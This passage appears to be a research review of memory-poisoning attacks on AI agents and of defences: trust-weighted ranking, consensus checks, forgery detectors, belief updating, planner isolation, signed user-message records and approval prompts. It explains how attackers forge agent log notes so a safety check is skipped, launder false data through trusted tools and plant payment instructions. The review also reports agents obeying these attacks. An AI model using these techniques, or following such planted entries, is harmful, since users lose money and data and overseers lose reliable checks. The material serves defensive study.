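Aegis, the memory layer in the playlist experiment, ranks entries by a weighted sum of several terms. The two that matter here are an entry's similarity to the question and a fixed value for its trust label:

score(m) = wₛ · sim(q, m) + wₜ · τ(m)

Here q is the question, m is the memory, and wₛ and wₜ are the weights for similarity and trust. The value τ is 0 for an untrusted memory, 0.7 for one from the user's conversations and 1 for one from the system.

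Suppose a trusted memory T competes with an attacker's memory A, and the other terms are equal. T ranks higher if

wₛ · sim(q, T) + wₜ · τ(T) > wₛ · sim(q, A) + wₜ · τ(A)

which rearranges to

sim(q, A) − sim(q, T) < wₜ · (τ(T) − τ(A)) / wₛ

The trusted memory outranks the attacker's as long as the attacker's similarity advantage is smaller than the margin on the right-hand side of the inequality. The main text of Karunanidhi's paper reverses this inequality, but a figure caption gives it correctly.

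Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60. A user's entry scores 0.7 higher on trust than an untrusted one, which could offset a similarity deficit of up to 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. But the false entries reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the true evidence was. Karunanidhi then tried a trust weight of 0.35 and a similarity weight of 0.45, which raise the deficit that trust can offset to 0.544.

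For example, suppose the true playlist entry has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82. With the shipped weights, the true entry scores 0.405 and the false one 0.492, so the false entry ranks higher. With the revised weights, the true entry scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369, so the true entry ranks higher.

The results for 120 questions followed this arithmetic.

| Setting | Accuracy | Utility retained | Share of retrieved entries that were false | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
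|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, revised weights | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80). They did move a trusted entry into first place on 13% of questions, so the 0.32 advantage is presumably an average. Karunanidhi, who chose the original weight by intuition, reports the accuracy result as a negative finding about the product's default setting.

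The revised weights almost always put a trusted entry first, but they didn't remove all the false ones. The agent retrieved 15 entries per question, so 8.8% is about 1.3 false entries, compared with all three with no defence.

### True information with an untrusted label

Some entries from untrusted channels are true. With the revised weights, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one only if its similarity is more than 0.544 higher. Each question had its own store of about 250 entries, mostly from the same person's chats, so there were usually enough trusted entries within that margin to fill all 15 places in the results. Karunanidhi predicted that true untrusted entries would disappear from the results along with false ones, and built two more versions of the data to check.

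In the first version, the false entries stayed in the store, and harmless entries labeled untrusted made up 18.7% of it. About 94% of the untrusted entries were therefore harmless. The revised weights raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700 and removed every harmless untrusted entry from the results. Removing those entries did no damage because none of them contained an answer.

Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound because the weights also removed harmless entries that could have distracted the agent. That explanation may be incomplete, since such entries took up only 6.6% of the retrieved places without the defence, yet accuracy was more than 22 points higher than the same weights achieved on the original data.

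The second version contained no false entries, but the entries that held the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without trust ranking and fell to 0.042 with the revised weights, because the system retrieved no entries containing an answer for any of the 120 questions. The agent said it didn't know in 96.2% of its replies, so users would mostly have lost information rather than received wrong answers.

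This was a deliberate worst case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so an assistant with 10% of its evidence in untrusted entries would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Strict provenance rules would increase the untrusted share, because they also mark many of the agent's own notes as untrusted.

The revised weights also removed a larger share of honest outsiders' entries than of the attacker's. In the original data, some false entries were still retrieved because they matched the questions so closely that fewer trusted entries were within the margin. True entries with the same label matched less closely, and none were retrieved.

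Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is both safe and usable in this kind of scoring, but tested only two settings with one embedding model. A margin just above 0.32 might stop these false entries and still allow some true but untrusted ones. But it would probably fail against an adaptive attacker, because entries tuned to the search system could have a larger advantage.

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes a quota on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources. An agent that retrieves 15 entries, for example, might reserve three places for untrusted ones. Untrusted entries could not take a fourth place however closely they matched the query, and trusted entries could not take the three reserved places. Karunanidhi did not build or test the quota, and notes that it would still depend on correct labels, which laundering can undermine.

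A quota of three would have made no difference to the original attack, which planted exactly three false entries per question. Untrusted entries would also still be ranked against each other by similarity, so if the true answer and the false one both came from the web, the false entries could fill all the reserved places. The quota would work better with a second rule for choosing among untrusted entries, such as a limit on how many can come from the same source.

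### Checking memories against one another

A system can also look for false memories without trust labels, by checking whether the retrieved entries agree. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed such a check for entries that seem reasonable but cause harm in particular situations. One example is a memory containing the instruction to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which sounds like sensible office advice but helps the attacker when a phishing email arrives.

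A-MemGuard handles each request in five steps:

1. It retrieves several related memories, four in the main tests.
2. For each memory separately, a language model explains how that memory bears on the request. A-MemGuard reduces the explanation to a reasoning path, which is a short chain of entities and the relations between them.
3. A judge model reads all the paths and writes a consensus plan.
4. The judge compares each path with this plan, and A-MemGuard sets aside the memories whose paths don't fit.
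5. The agent plans its action from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a path that A-MemGuard rejected earlier, the agent has to revise it.

The rejected paths form a separate store of "lessons". This store is meant to break a cycle in which an agent acts on a false memory, saves the result as a successful precedent and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both small models from 2024. The next table shows results against the direct-access attack AgentPoison with two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

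| Agent | Health records: poisoned memory retrieved | Health records: attack succeeded | Question answering: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100%, 2.1% | 100%, 36.2% | 36.0%, 23.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100%, 2.1% | 100%, 36.2% | 48.1%, 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100%, 2.1% | 100%, 12.8% | 28.2%, 18.0% |
| Llama, REALM | 100%, 0% | 100%, 6.4% | 53.8%, 34.4% |

Against attackers who could only send queries, the defence cut the average success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% on Llama. These reductions are large but smaller than the cut of over 95% that *A-MemGuard* claims in its abstract and on its ICML conference page. That figure matches only the retrieval column for health records. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by between 11% and 94%, depending on the agent and the task.

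The gap between the two health-record columns is also puzzling. With DPR, the poisoned memory got through about 2% of the time, yet the attack succeeded 36% of the time. Most of those successes must have had another cause, which Wei and colleagues do not identify. The sample was probably small, since most of the health-record percentages are multiples of 1/47.

Removing both the consensus check and the lessons from the Llama agent with DPR raised the attack success rate from 36.2% to 71.3%. Removing only the lessons raised it to 40.6%, so the consensus check provided most of the protection against this attack. The lessons had a larger effect on ordinary accuracy, which fell from 63.8% to 38.3% without them.

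The check also worked better when it had more memories to compare. Attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time with two memories per request and 4.3% of the time with eight. But in Karunanidhi's tests without an attack, retrieving more entries lowered accuracy on questions that combine facts from several sessions, from 74.2% with 15 entries to 61.3% with 50, because the model counted irrelevant entries that looked plausible.

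Accuracy on harmless tasks rose in four of the eight combinations of agent and task and fell in the other four, with changes ranging from −11.7 to +14.1 points. Generating and comparing the reasoning paths also takes computation, and on health records it raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) from about 3,600 to 7,800.

Wei and colleagues argue that consensus works because harmful memories lead to different reasoning than harmless ones. They turned records of harmless and malicious interactions into graphs of entities and relations, and found that the two groups shared fewer than 1% of their links. But that result doesn't show that harmless memories agree with one another. Two sets of harmless records about different tasks might share just as few links, leaving no consensus to compare a harmful memory with.

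### When false memories are in the majority

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of an agent's memory is malicious. But A-MemGuard compares only the entries it retrieves for a request, so an attacker only needs most of those entries to be false, such as three out of four.

This could easily have happened in the playlist experiment, where the search returned all three false entries for every question. If those three had been among the top four results, a consensus check would probably have discarded the true count. The check might also have recorded the correct reasoning as a mistake, which would have steered the agent away from the truth later.

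FARMA, the attack in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, deliberately creates such a majority. The attacker can write to the memory store and label entries as the agent's own verified reasoning. The attacker forges notes that record a required safety check as already done, so the agent skips it. The attacker plants three notes, then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

The study tested the attack on agents that import health records, answer questions and shop online. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted once the forged notes were in its memory. The health-record results were the same for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, while the other two tasks used only GPT-4o-mini.

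| Task | No defence | A-MemGuard with simple rules | A-MemGuard with an LLM judge | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | Not tested | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | Not tested | 0% |

A-MemGuard stopped none of the attacks on the health-record agent, and with about 50 trials per setting, its small improvements on the other tasks could be due to chance. However, the attacked agent's memory appears to have been empty before the forgeries were added, so there may have been no genuine entries to form a different consensus. The result shows what happens when the assumption that most memories are genuine fails completely, but not how many forgeries it would take to defeat the defense in a normal memory store.

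The attack worked less well on the question-answering and shopping agents than on the health-record agent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* suggests this is because the first two could see other evidence when they made a decision, such as retrieved passages or product listings, while the health-record agent had only its memory. If so, showing an agent current evidence alongside its memories may help more than comparing the memories with each other.

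The entries in an attack can make different claims and still work together. In the attack *MemIncept* describes, an attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that leave memories in the agent's store. Each memory looks harmless, but retrieved together they lead the agent towards the attacker's outcome. The study reports success rates comparable to those of openly malicious entries, and automated filters and human reviewers found the harmless-looking entries hard to flag. A consensus check could have trouble with them too, because none of them has to stand out from the others.

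Consensus checking can't work when there is only one relevant memory. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in this case. Personal assistants will often have only one relevant memory, because a user may have mentioned a fact only once.

### Signs of forgery and coordination

SENTINEL, the defence proposed together with FARMA, examines each entry for signs of forged reasoning, so it doesn't depend on an honest majority. Its first four layers look for suspicious keywords, label the entry by its declared source, reject entries from unknown sources and search for further suspicious patterns. A fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, checks for five signs:

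- The entry comes from an outside source but reads like the agent's own decision log.
- It claims more earlier runs than the memory store contains.
- It uses many stock phrases about established practice.
- It claims a perfect record over a large number of runs.
- Its opening follows the format of a standard log entry.

The guard scores each of the five signs from 0 to 1 and rejects the entry if the average is above 0.5, so at least three signs have to be present. The filter adds less than a millisecond to each write because it uses fixed rules instead of a language model.

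On health records, the Reasoning Guard stopped every attack by itself, and every attack succeeded when the researchers removed it. The source labels didn't help because the attacker could fill in the source field. Signed entries like those in MemLineage would make that harder for an attacker without the agent's key.

The check on claimed runs is the most promising of the five because it tests a claim against a record, but as designed, that record is the memory store. The number of runs claimed in each of FARMA's later notes is no higher than the number of forged notes already in the store, so the two would match if the guard had let the earlier notes in. A count from the framework's own log of completed safety checks would be harder to fake.

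SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless reasoning records, so its false positive rate on similar material is probably below 1%. Most of those records came from the three kinds of agent that the researchers used to test the attack. The list of stock phrases came from FARMA's templates, which helps explain why rewording the forgeries was enough to defeat SENTINEL.

Records of who wrote the entries and when can also reveal a coordinated attack, even if the attacker rewords the entries. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks whether suspiciously many of the entries retrieved for a request share a writer, arrived in a short burst or came from the same context. It flags clear cases without a language model, sends borderline ones to an LLM judge and lets the rest through.

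The tests covered 12 attacks and 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset. A judge that looked at one entry at a time caught no poisoned entries when it ran on Mistral 7B and 31% of them on Llama 3.1 70B. The metadata check caught at least 93% in both cases. Overall, the combined system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge.

Deshmukh and Das also calibrate the judge on harmless examples to limit false positives. If the defender chooses a target rate α and uses N harmless examples, the expected false positive rate is at most α + 1/(N + 1). This bound was about 8.2% in their tests. Such guarantees assume that harmless entries in real use resemble the calibration examples.

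This approach suits a memory that many people write to. It works less well for a personal assistant, where most honest entries come from one user, and an afternoon spent describing a project will produce a burst of related notes. An attacker who used several accounts and spread the entries over weeks would be harder to detect.

### Storing degrees of belief

Ranking and consensus both start from a list of separate entries, even if several concern the same fact. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory called Nous that combines entries about the same fact into a probability for each possible value. Instead of storing one note that the user has 20 playlists and another that the user has 15, Nous might store a 95% probability for 20 and 5% for 15.

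Nous updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem. When a report with reliability r gives the value o, the new probability of each candidate value v is proportional to the old one multiplied by a factor L(v):

P′(v) ∝ L(v) · P(v)

The factor is r for the reported value and (1 − r)/(n − 1) for each of the others, where r is the reliability of the report and n is the number of candidates. Suppose the only candidates are 20 and 15 playlists, which start out equally likely, and the user mentions 20 four times with a reliability of 0.9. Each mention multiplies the odds in favour of 20 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after four mentions the odds are 6,561 to 1.

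This method helps only if the reliability values differ. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Singh found that keeping the newest value was about as accurate as the full calculation, because the test contains few contradictions and every statement had the same reliability. Singh then had a model estimate reliability from wording, so that "maybe" lowered it and "confirmed" raised it. On a new set of invented contradictions, Nous chose the correct value every time in the four realistic groups of cases, compared with 67% of the time for keeping the newest value and 90% for a model that read all the statements.

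A fifth group reversed the pattern, with hesitant true statements and confident false ones. Nous got all of these wrong. An attacker can arrange this simply by sounding certain, and Singh's confidently worded false statements received an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore limits reliability by the trust given to the source:

r = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score is how much the channel is trusted, and the content score is an estimate of reliability based on the wording. A confident claim on a web page might have a content score of 0.96 and a provenance score of 0.2, so its reliability would be 0.2. Confident wording can't raise the reliability of an untrusted source, though cautious wording can still lower that of a trusted one.

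Singh simulated an attacker who sent false reports through a channel with a trust value of 0.2, against a belief based on four trusted reports. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials.

| Memory strategy | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
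| Update by wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Update with the provenance cap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the most frequent value failed once false reports outnumbered true ones, much as a consensus check does. The capped version resisted any number of false reports when the channel's trust value was 0.5 or lower, but failed when it was above about 0.55.

With two candidate values, the formula explains this limit because a report with a reliability of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged. Above 0.5, each report adds a little support, so enough repetition will eventually make the reported value the more likely one. With n candidates, the break-even reliability is 1/n, or 0.2 for five. A trust value that is safe for a fact with two candidates may therefore be unsafe for a fact with five.

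Below the break-even point, a report counts as evidence against its own claim, so the attacker's flood of reports at a reliability of 0.2 strengthened the true belief. For the same reason, repeating the truth through an untrusted channel would weaken it. In the playlist example, seven reports of the correct value, 20, at a reliability of 0.2 would reduce the odds in its favor from 6,561 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, and the agent would then believe 15. Singh does not report a test of this. A simple fix would be to treat any report below the break-even point as no evidence.

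The cap does not stop laundering, in which a false report passes through a trusted tool and inherits that tool's trust value. When the same false report was laundered this way, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The success rate fell to 0% when Singh gave the report the trust value of its original source, but Nous cannot trace that source itself. Singh also supplied the correct trust value for every channel, so the experiments tested the updating rule but not the labelling it depends on.

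The cap also blocks true corrections from untrusted channels. When correct updates had a trust value of 0.3, average accuracy in the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54%, and accuracy in the group with the most conflicting reports fell to 21%. Ignoring reports below the break-even point would not solve this, because the agent would still keep its old belief. In a small demonstration with a coding assistant, Nous rejected a false claim on the web that the project had switched databases, but also rejected a true correction from a low-trust source.

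Nous records how surprising each report is as −log₂ P(o), where P(o) is the probability it assigned to the reported value beforehand. A high score means the report contradicts a firm belief, whatever the trust value of its source. An agent could use this score to decide when to ask the user instead of silently keeping the old value, although Singh did not test this.

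## Limiting what a false belief can cause

Some false beliefs will get past every screen, label and ranking rule, so other defences restrict what those beliefs can make the agent do. They keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, take permissions only from the user's own words, or make the agent stop and ask the user. These measures protect payments and private files much better than they protect the accuracy of the agent's answers.

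### Separating the planner from untrusted text

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) both divide an agent's work between two language models. A planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools. The framework stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.

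Suppose a user asks for a summary of their three latest emails, to go to a colleague as a message. In FIDES, the task takes three steps:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the framework stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable, and the framework stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable, and the framework inserts the summary.

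An instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't carry it out. The instruction could still make that model write a false or empty summary.

Some tasks require the planner to know what the text contains, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A FIDES planner can open a variable and read it, but doing so restricts what the planner may do afterwards. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. A policy may then let the planner act on that answer.

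Garby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such systems often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should look closely at these exceptions. A yes-or-no answer can't carry an injected command, but it can be false. A wrong "yes" to "Is this invoice due?" could lead the planner to pay it.

### How labels decide which calls to refuse

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the system produces new data z from x and y, it combines their labels:

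label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels. The result is untrusted if either input is, and its permitted readers are only those on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol. The planner's context also has a label, which becomes untrusted when the planner opens an untrusted variable.

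Before each tool call, the framework checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a decision made in a trusted context, and the policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted. When a tool sends data out, the policy can require that every recipient be allowed to read it. If a call breaks the policy, the framework refuses it or asks the user to approve it.

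Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks, while FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. The checks also blocked legitimate work. With no attack, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged equally over the benchmark's four environments. An ordinary agent completed 84% without the checks and 42% with them.

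The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence about false beliefs than about hijacked actions, because Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only the text of an answer or message without redirecting the planner or leaking private data. They also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the labels were fitted to the attacks being tested.

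### The customer list and the playlist count

FIDES and CaMeL track labels within a session. To protect long-term memory, they would also have to save each entry's label and restore it at retrieval. In the customer-list case, the agent has saved a web page's instruction as its own note. If the label were saved too, the note would come back as an untrusted variable when the user asks about backups weeks later. The planner would receive only the variable's name, not the instruction to send the list. If it opened the note and tried to follow it, the transfer would break both rules, because the context would then be untrusted and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the list.

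The protection is weaker if the user asks the agent to send a file to the backup address and the attacker has planted a false address in memory. The plan is then legitimate, and only one of its arguments is false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the models fixes which actions run and in what order, but untrusted content can still shape the values those actions use. The policy therefore has to require a trusted recipient or check who may read the file. Costa and colleagues' test policies did not check tool arguments in this way, so their results are weak evidence about false addresses.

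In the playlist case, the planner correctly decides to search memory, have the quarantined model extract the number, and report it to the user. The quarantined model reads the false entry and returns 15. Nobody has subverted an instruction, and the agent has taken no consequential action. FIDES treats a reply to the user as inconsequential by default, so the wrong count reaches the user.

A stricter policy could also check replies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) extended CaMeL's policies to the final answer, and only the strictest of three versions stopped every attack that corrupted data. But an assistant that could never repeat untrusted information could not tell its user what an email or web page contained. Showing the user where the answer came from is more practical. FIDES already attaches a label to its final response, which an interface could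 display.

### What happens to permission in a long session

Other systems use the user's request to determine what an agent may do. In Progent, a language model uses the request to write a policy that lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments. This works only if the text that Progent treats as the user's request actually came from the user.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each time, the program inserted the model's summary of the session as a user message, where a permission system would look for the latest request. Dabirsiaghi had already shown that summaries can attribute an attacker's words to the user, and this study examined how that error affects the permission system.

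In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After the agent's context is compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as a request and writes a new policy that allows the payment.

Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't change. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second of two tasks in 41 of 60 sessions with per-request policies, but in only 7 of 60 with a fixed one. The weakness is therefore in the per-request version.

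Plain false data was harder to stop than injected instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries they wrote that kept the attacker's details. They mostly did not flag an account number presented as ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that contained a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the false account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

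Fei and colleagues prove that this problem limits any permission system that sees text without knowing who wrote it:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the system allows a payment to an account in a genuine record, and p_A is the probability for a forged one. P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV is their total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how well anyone could tell the two cases apart. If the attacker imitates the genuine record perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system will allow payments to accounts in forged records as often as to those in genuine ones, even with a better summarising prompt or a stronger model.

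### Checking the complete record of the user's messages

The solution that Fei and colleagues propose is to give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the permission system reads the user's original messages. The defence has three steps:

1. When a user message arrives, the framework adds a cryptographic tag that covers the text, the session and the message's place in the order.
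2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every tagged message word for word and signs the complete ordered list.
3. Before the model writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the new policy permits no actions.

Without the last two checks, an attacker who can edit a saved session might mislead the agent with genuine messages, by replaying an old payment request or removing the user's cancellation of it.

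The researchers reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction. The table counts attacks and user tasks that the agent completed.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary, as tool output | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
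| Gate | Summary, as tool output | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| No compaction | Full session | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that succeeded with the gate had also succeeded without compaction. In this test, the gate did little better than moving the summary out of the user's position. Its advantage is clearer in the rent example, where a policy based only on the latest message left the recipient unrestricted every time, because the user had given the landlord's account earlier.

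Fei and colleagues also tried eight ways of tampering with the records, including replaying and omitting messages. The gate either passed on exactly what the user had written or allowed nothing. The gate's designers ran these tests themselves, on replayed sessions, and have not yet built it into a commercial agent.

The gate can't help when the user leaves the choice to a document, for example by telling the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. It also treats pasted text as the user's own, so it would probably accept the text behind a "Summarize with AI" button. CaMeL, which attaches permissions to individual values, did fairly well after compaction without the gate, with 3 of 36 banking attacks succeeding. Neither system corrects the agent's beliefs, so an agent that has read the summary may still give the wrong account number if the user asks for it.

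### Asking the user

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can ask the user to approve it, as in the last step of TMA-NM's action check. Separating trusted from untrusted data can reduce these requests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed for the tasks they completed on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, while FIDES needed about 19.

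Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It can ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, so that they don't have to approve each action based on it. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals and FIDES about 37. But one endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who overlooks a false item endorses that too.

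Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop any action that came from an attack. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice such attacks. The researchers recruited 303 people online, mostly frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks. In one, a note hidden in a CV biased an agent helping to choose a job candidate. In another, an altered questionnaire made a patient's depression score look dangerously high. The researchers told participants about the attacks only afterwards.

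Each participant saw one of three warnings. The table shows how often people reported anything unusual, counting those who were unsure.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The 8.6% in Li and colleagues' abstract is for the disclaimer alone, and the rate across all three warnings was 14.1%. They also class 85 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the 8.6% and 14.1% are probably shares of tasks rather than people. Far fewer could explain what had happened (2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the alert).

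The comparison between warnings is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their tables list 183, 60 and 60. With either set of numbers, the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. Such an alert also requires a way to detect the suspicious output, which is difficult when the attacker has planted only a plain falsehood.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. When a web search returned false citations, 50% of people noticed the attack with the alert, compared with 9.8% with the disclaimer. When the agent inflated one company's price in a travel comparison, which took more work to check, only 15% noticed with the alert, compared with 7.9% with the disclaimer. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

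Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a problem during a task. They did not ask participants to approve a particular payment or recipient, so their figures don't show how often a precise confirmation request would fail.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests may stop reading them. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar evidence in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect of the action clear.

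Even an attentive user may have little information for deciding whether to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. It recommends showing whether the user can undo an action and giving stronger warnings when they can't.

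*Options, Not Clicks* tested a different way to reduce prompts, in which users allow an action only within stated limits. Participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts. To protect against a false belief, the limit has to cover the value that the attacker changed. For example, permission to send files only to the stored backup address doesn't help if the attacker changed that address.

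### When a request reveals the error

In the rent example, a confirmation request that asks only whether to pay the rent hides the error. Adding the account number helps a user who remembers the right one. A better request would also show that the number came from a notice and differs from the one the user gave earlier. A framework that keeps origin labels and the user's original messages has all of this information.

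*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes similar principles for approval requests. A request should restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, show the action's overall consequence and make its claims checkable. In the customer-list case, the request would state that the user had asked only about backups and that approving the transfer would send customer data to an outside address found on a web page.

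The framework should fill in these details itself, because an agent that believes the false address may describe it as the company's usual backup location. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate the information in a prompt, and suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, but they leave the design to future work. None of the three warnings in the study by Li and colleagues showed where a remembered fact had come from, so its results don't establish how much showing the origin would help.

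Displaying the source also helps only if the user can judge the claim, as with the answers that TMA-NM leaves unprotected. A user can check the playlist count in Spotify, but for a medicine's dose, an independent source would be more useful than asking the user for approval.

Users are best placed to check claims about themselves, but asking them to confirm every such memory would soon tire them. A system might ask immediately about only payment details and destinations, and put the rest in a list the user can edit later.

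## Monitoring beliefs in use and repairing memory

A list of memories helps only if someone notices that an entry is wrong. The agent framework can monitor for signs that the agent's beliefs have changed, and it can repair the memory once a false belief is found. Most monitors are poor at detecting plain falsehoods because they have no trusted value to compare them with. Repair methods have produced better results, although some tests give the method the faulty entry in advance.

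### Asking the agent the same questions again

The most direct monitor is a belief probe like the one in the Belief Poisoning study, with the framework asking the agent fixed questions at intervals. The questions could include who the owner is, where backups go and which actions need confirmation. The framework would record each answer and the memories behind it, and raise an alarm if the answer differed from an approved one. It should question a temporary copy of the agent so that the probe doesn't end up in memory.

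A probe that compares each answer only with the previous one can miss a gradual change. Suppose an agent rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it agrees that payments need confirmation, and a change of 10 points raises an alarm. If the rating falls by 2 points a week, it will drop 40 points in 20 weeks without raising an alarm. Comparing each answer with the original would catch the change in week five, but someone would have to approve a new reference answer after every legitimate change.

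Probes also cover only the beliefs someone thought to ask about. A defender might check the backup address every week but is unlikely to check the number of Spotify playlists. Probes may also miss a false entry with a trigger, because an entry can affect the answer only if the probe retrieves it. In the sleeper study, questions on unrelated subjects rarely retrieved a false memory.

### Beliefs that shift through argument and reading

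An agent's answers can also change without any planted memory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task that filled their context window. They also tested behaviour by having the models choose between tools or actions that implied different positions.

In the debate and persuasion tasks, two models discussed 30 safety-related requests and 30 moral dilemmas for up to ten rounds. In the other two tasks, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched their subjects online, and it answered questions from a set of 51 political survey items. The table shows the share of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the share of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on facts.

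| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7%, 40.6% | 72.7%, 43.3% | 13.5%, 10.1% | 1.7%, 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9%, 40.0% | 27.2%, 37.8% | 18.4%, 17.8% | 10.6%, 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4%, 17.8% | 24.4%, 19.4% | 6.7%, 15.6% | 5.3%, 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4%, 23.9% | 37.8%, 25.0% | 12.2%, 9.1% | 10.1%, 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0%, 25.6% | 9.5%, 23.6% |
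| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2%, 23.3% | 10.8%, 24.7% |

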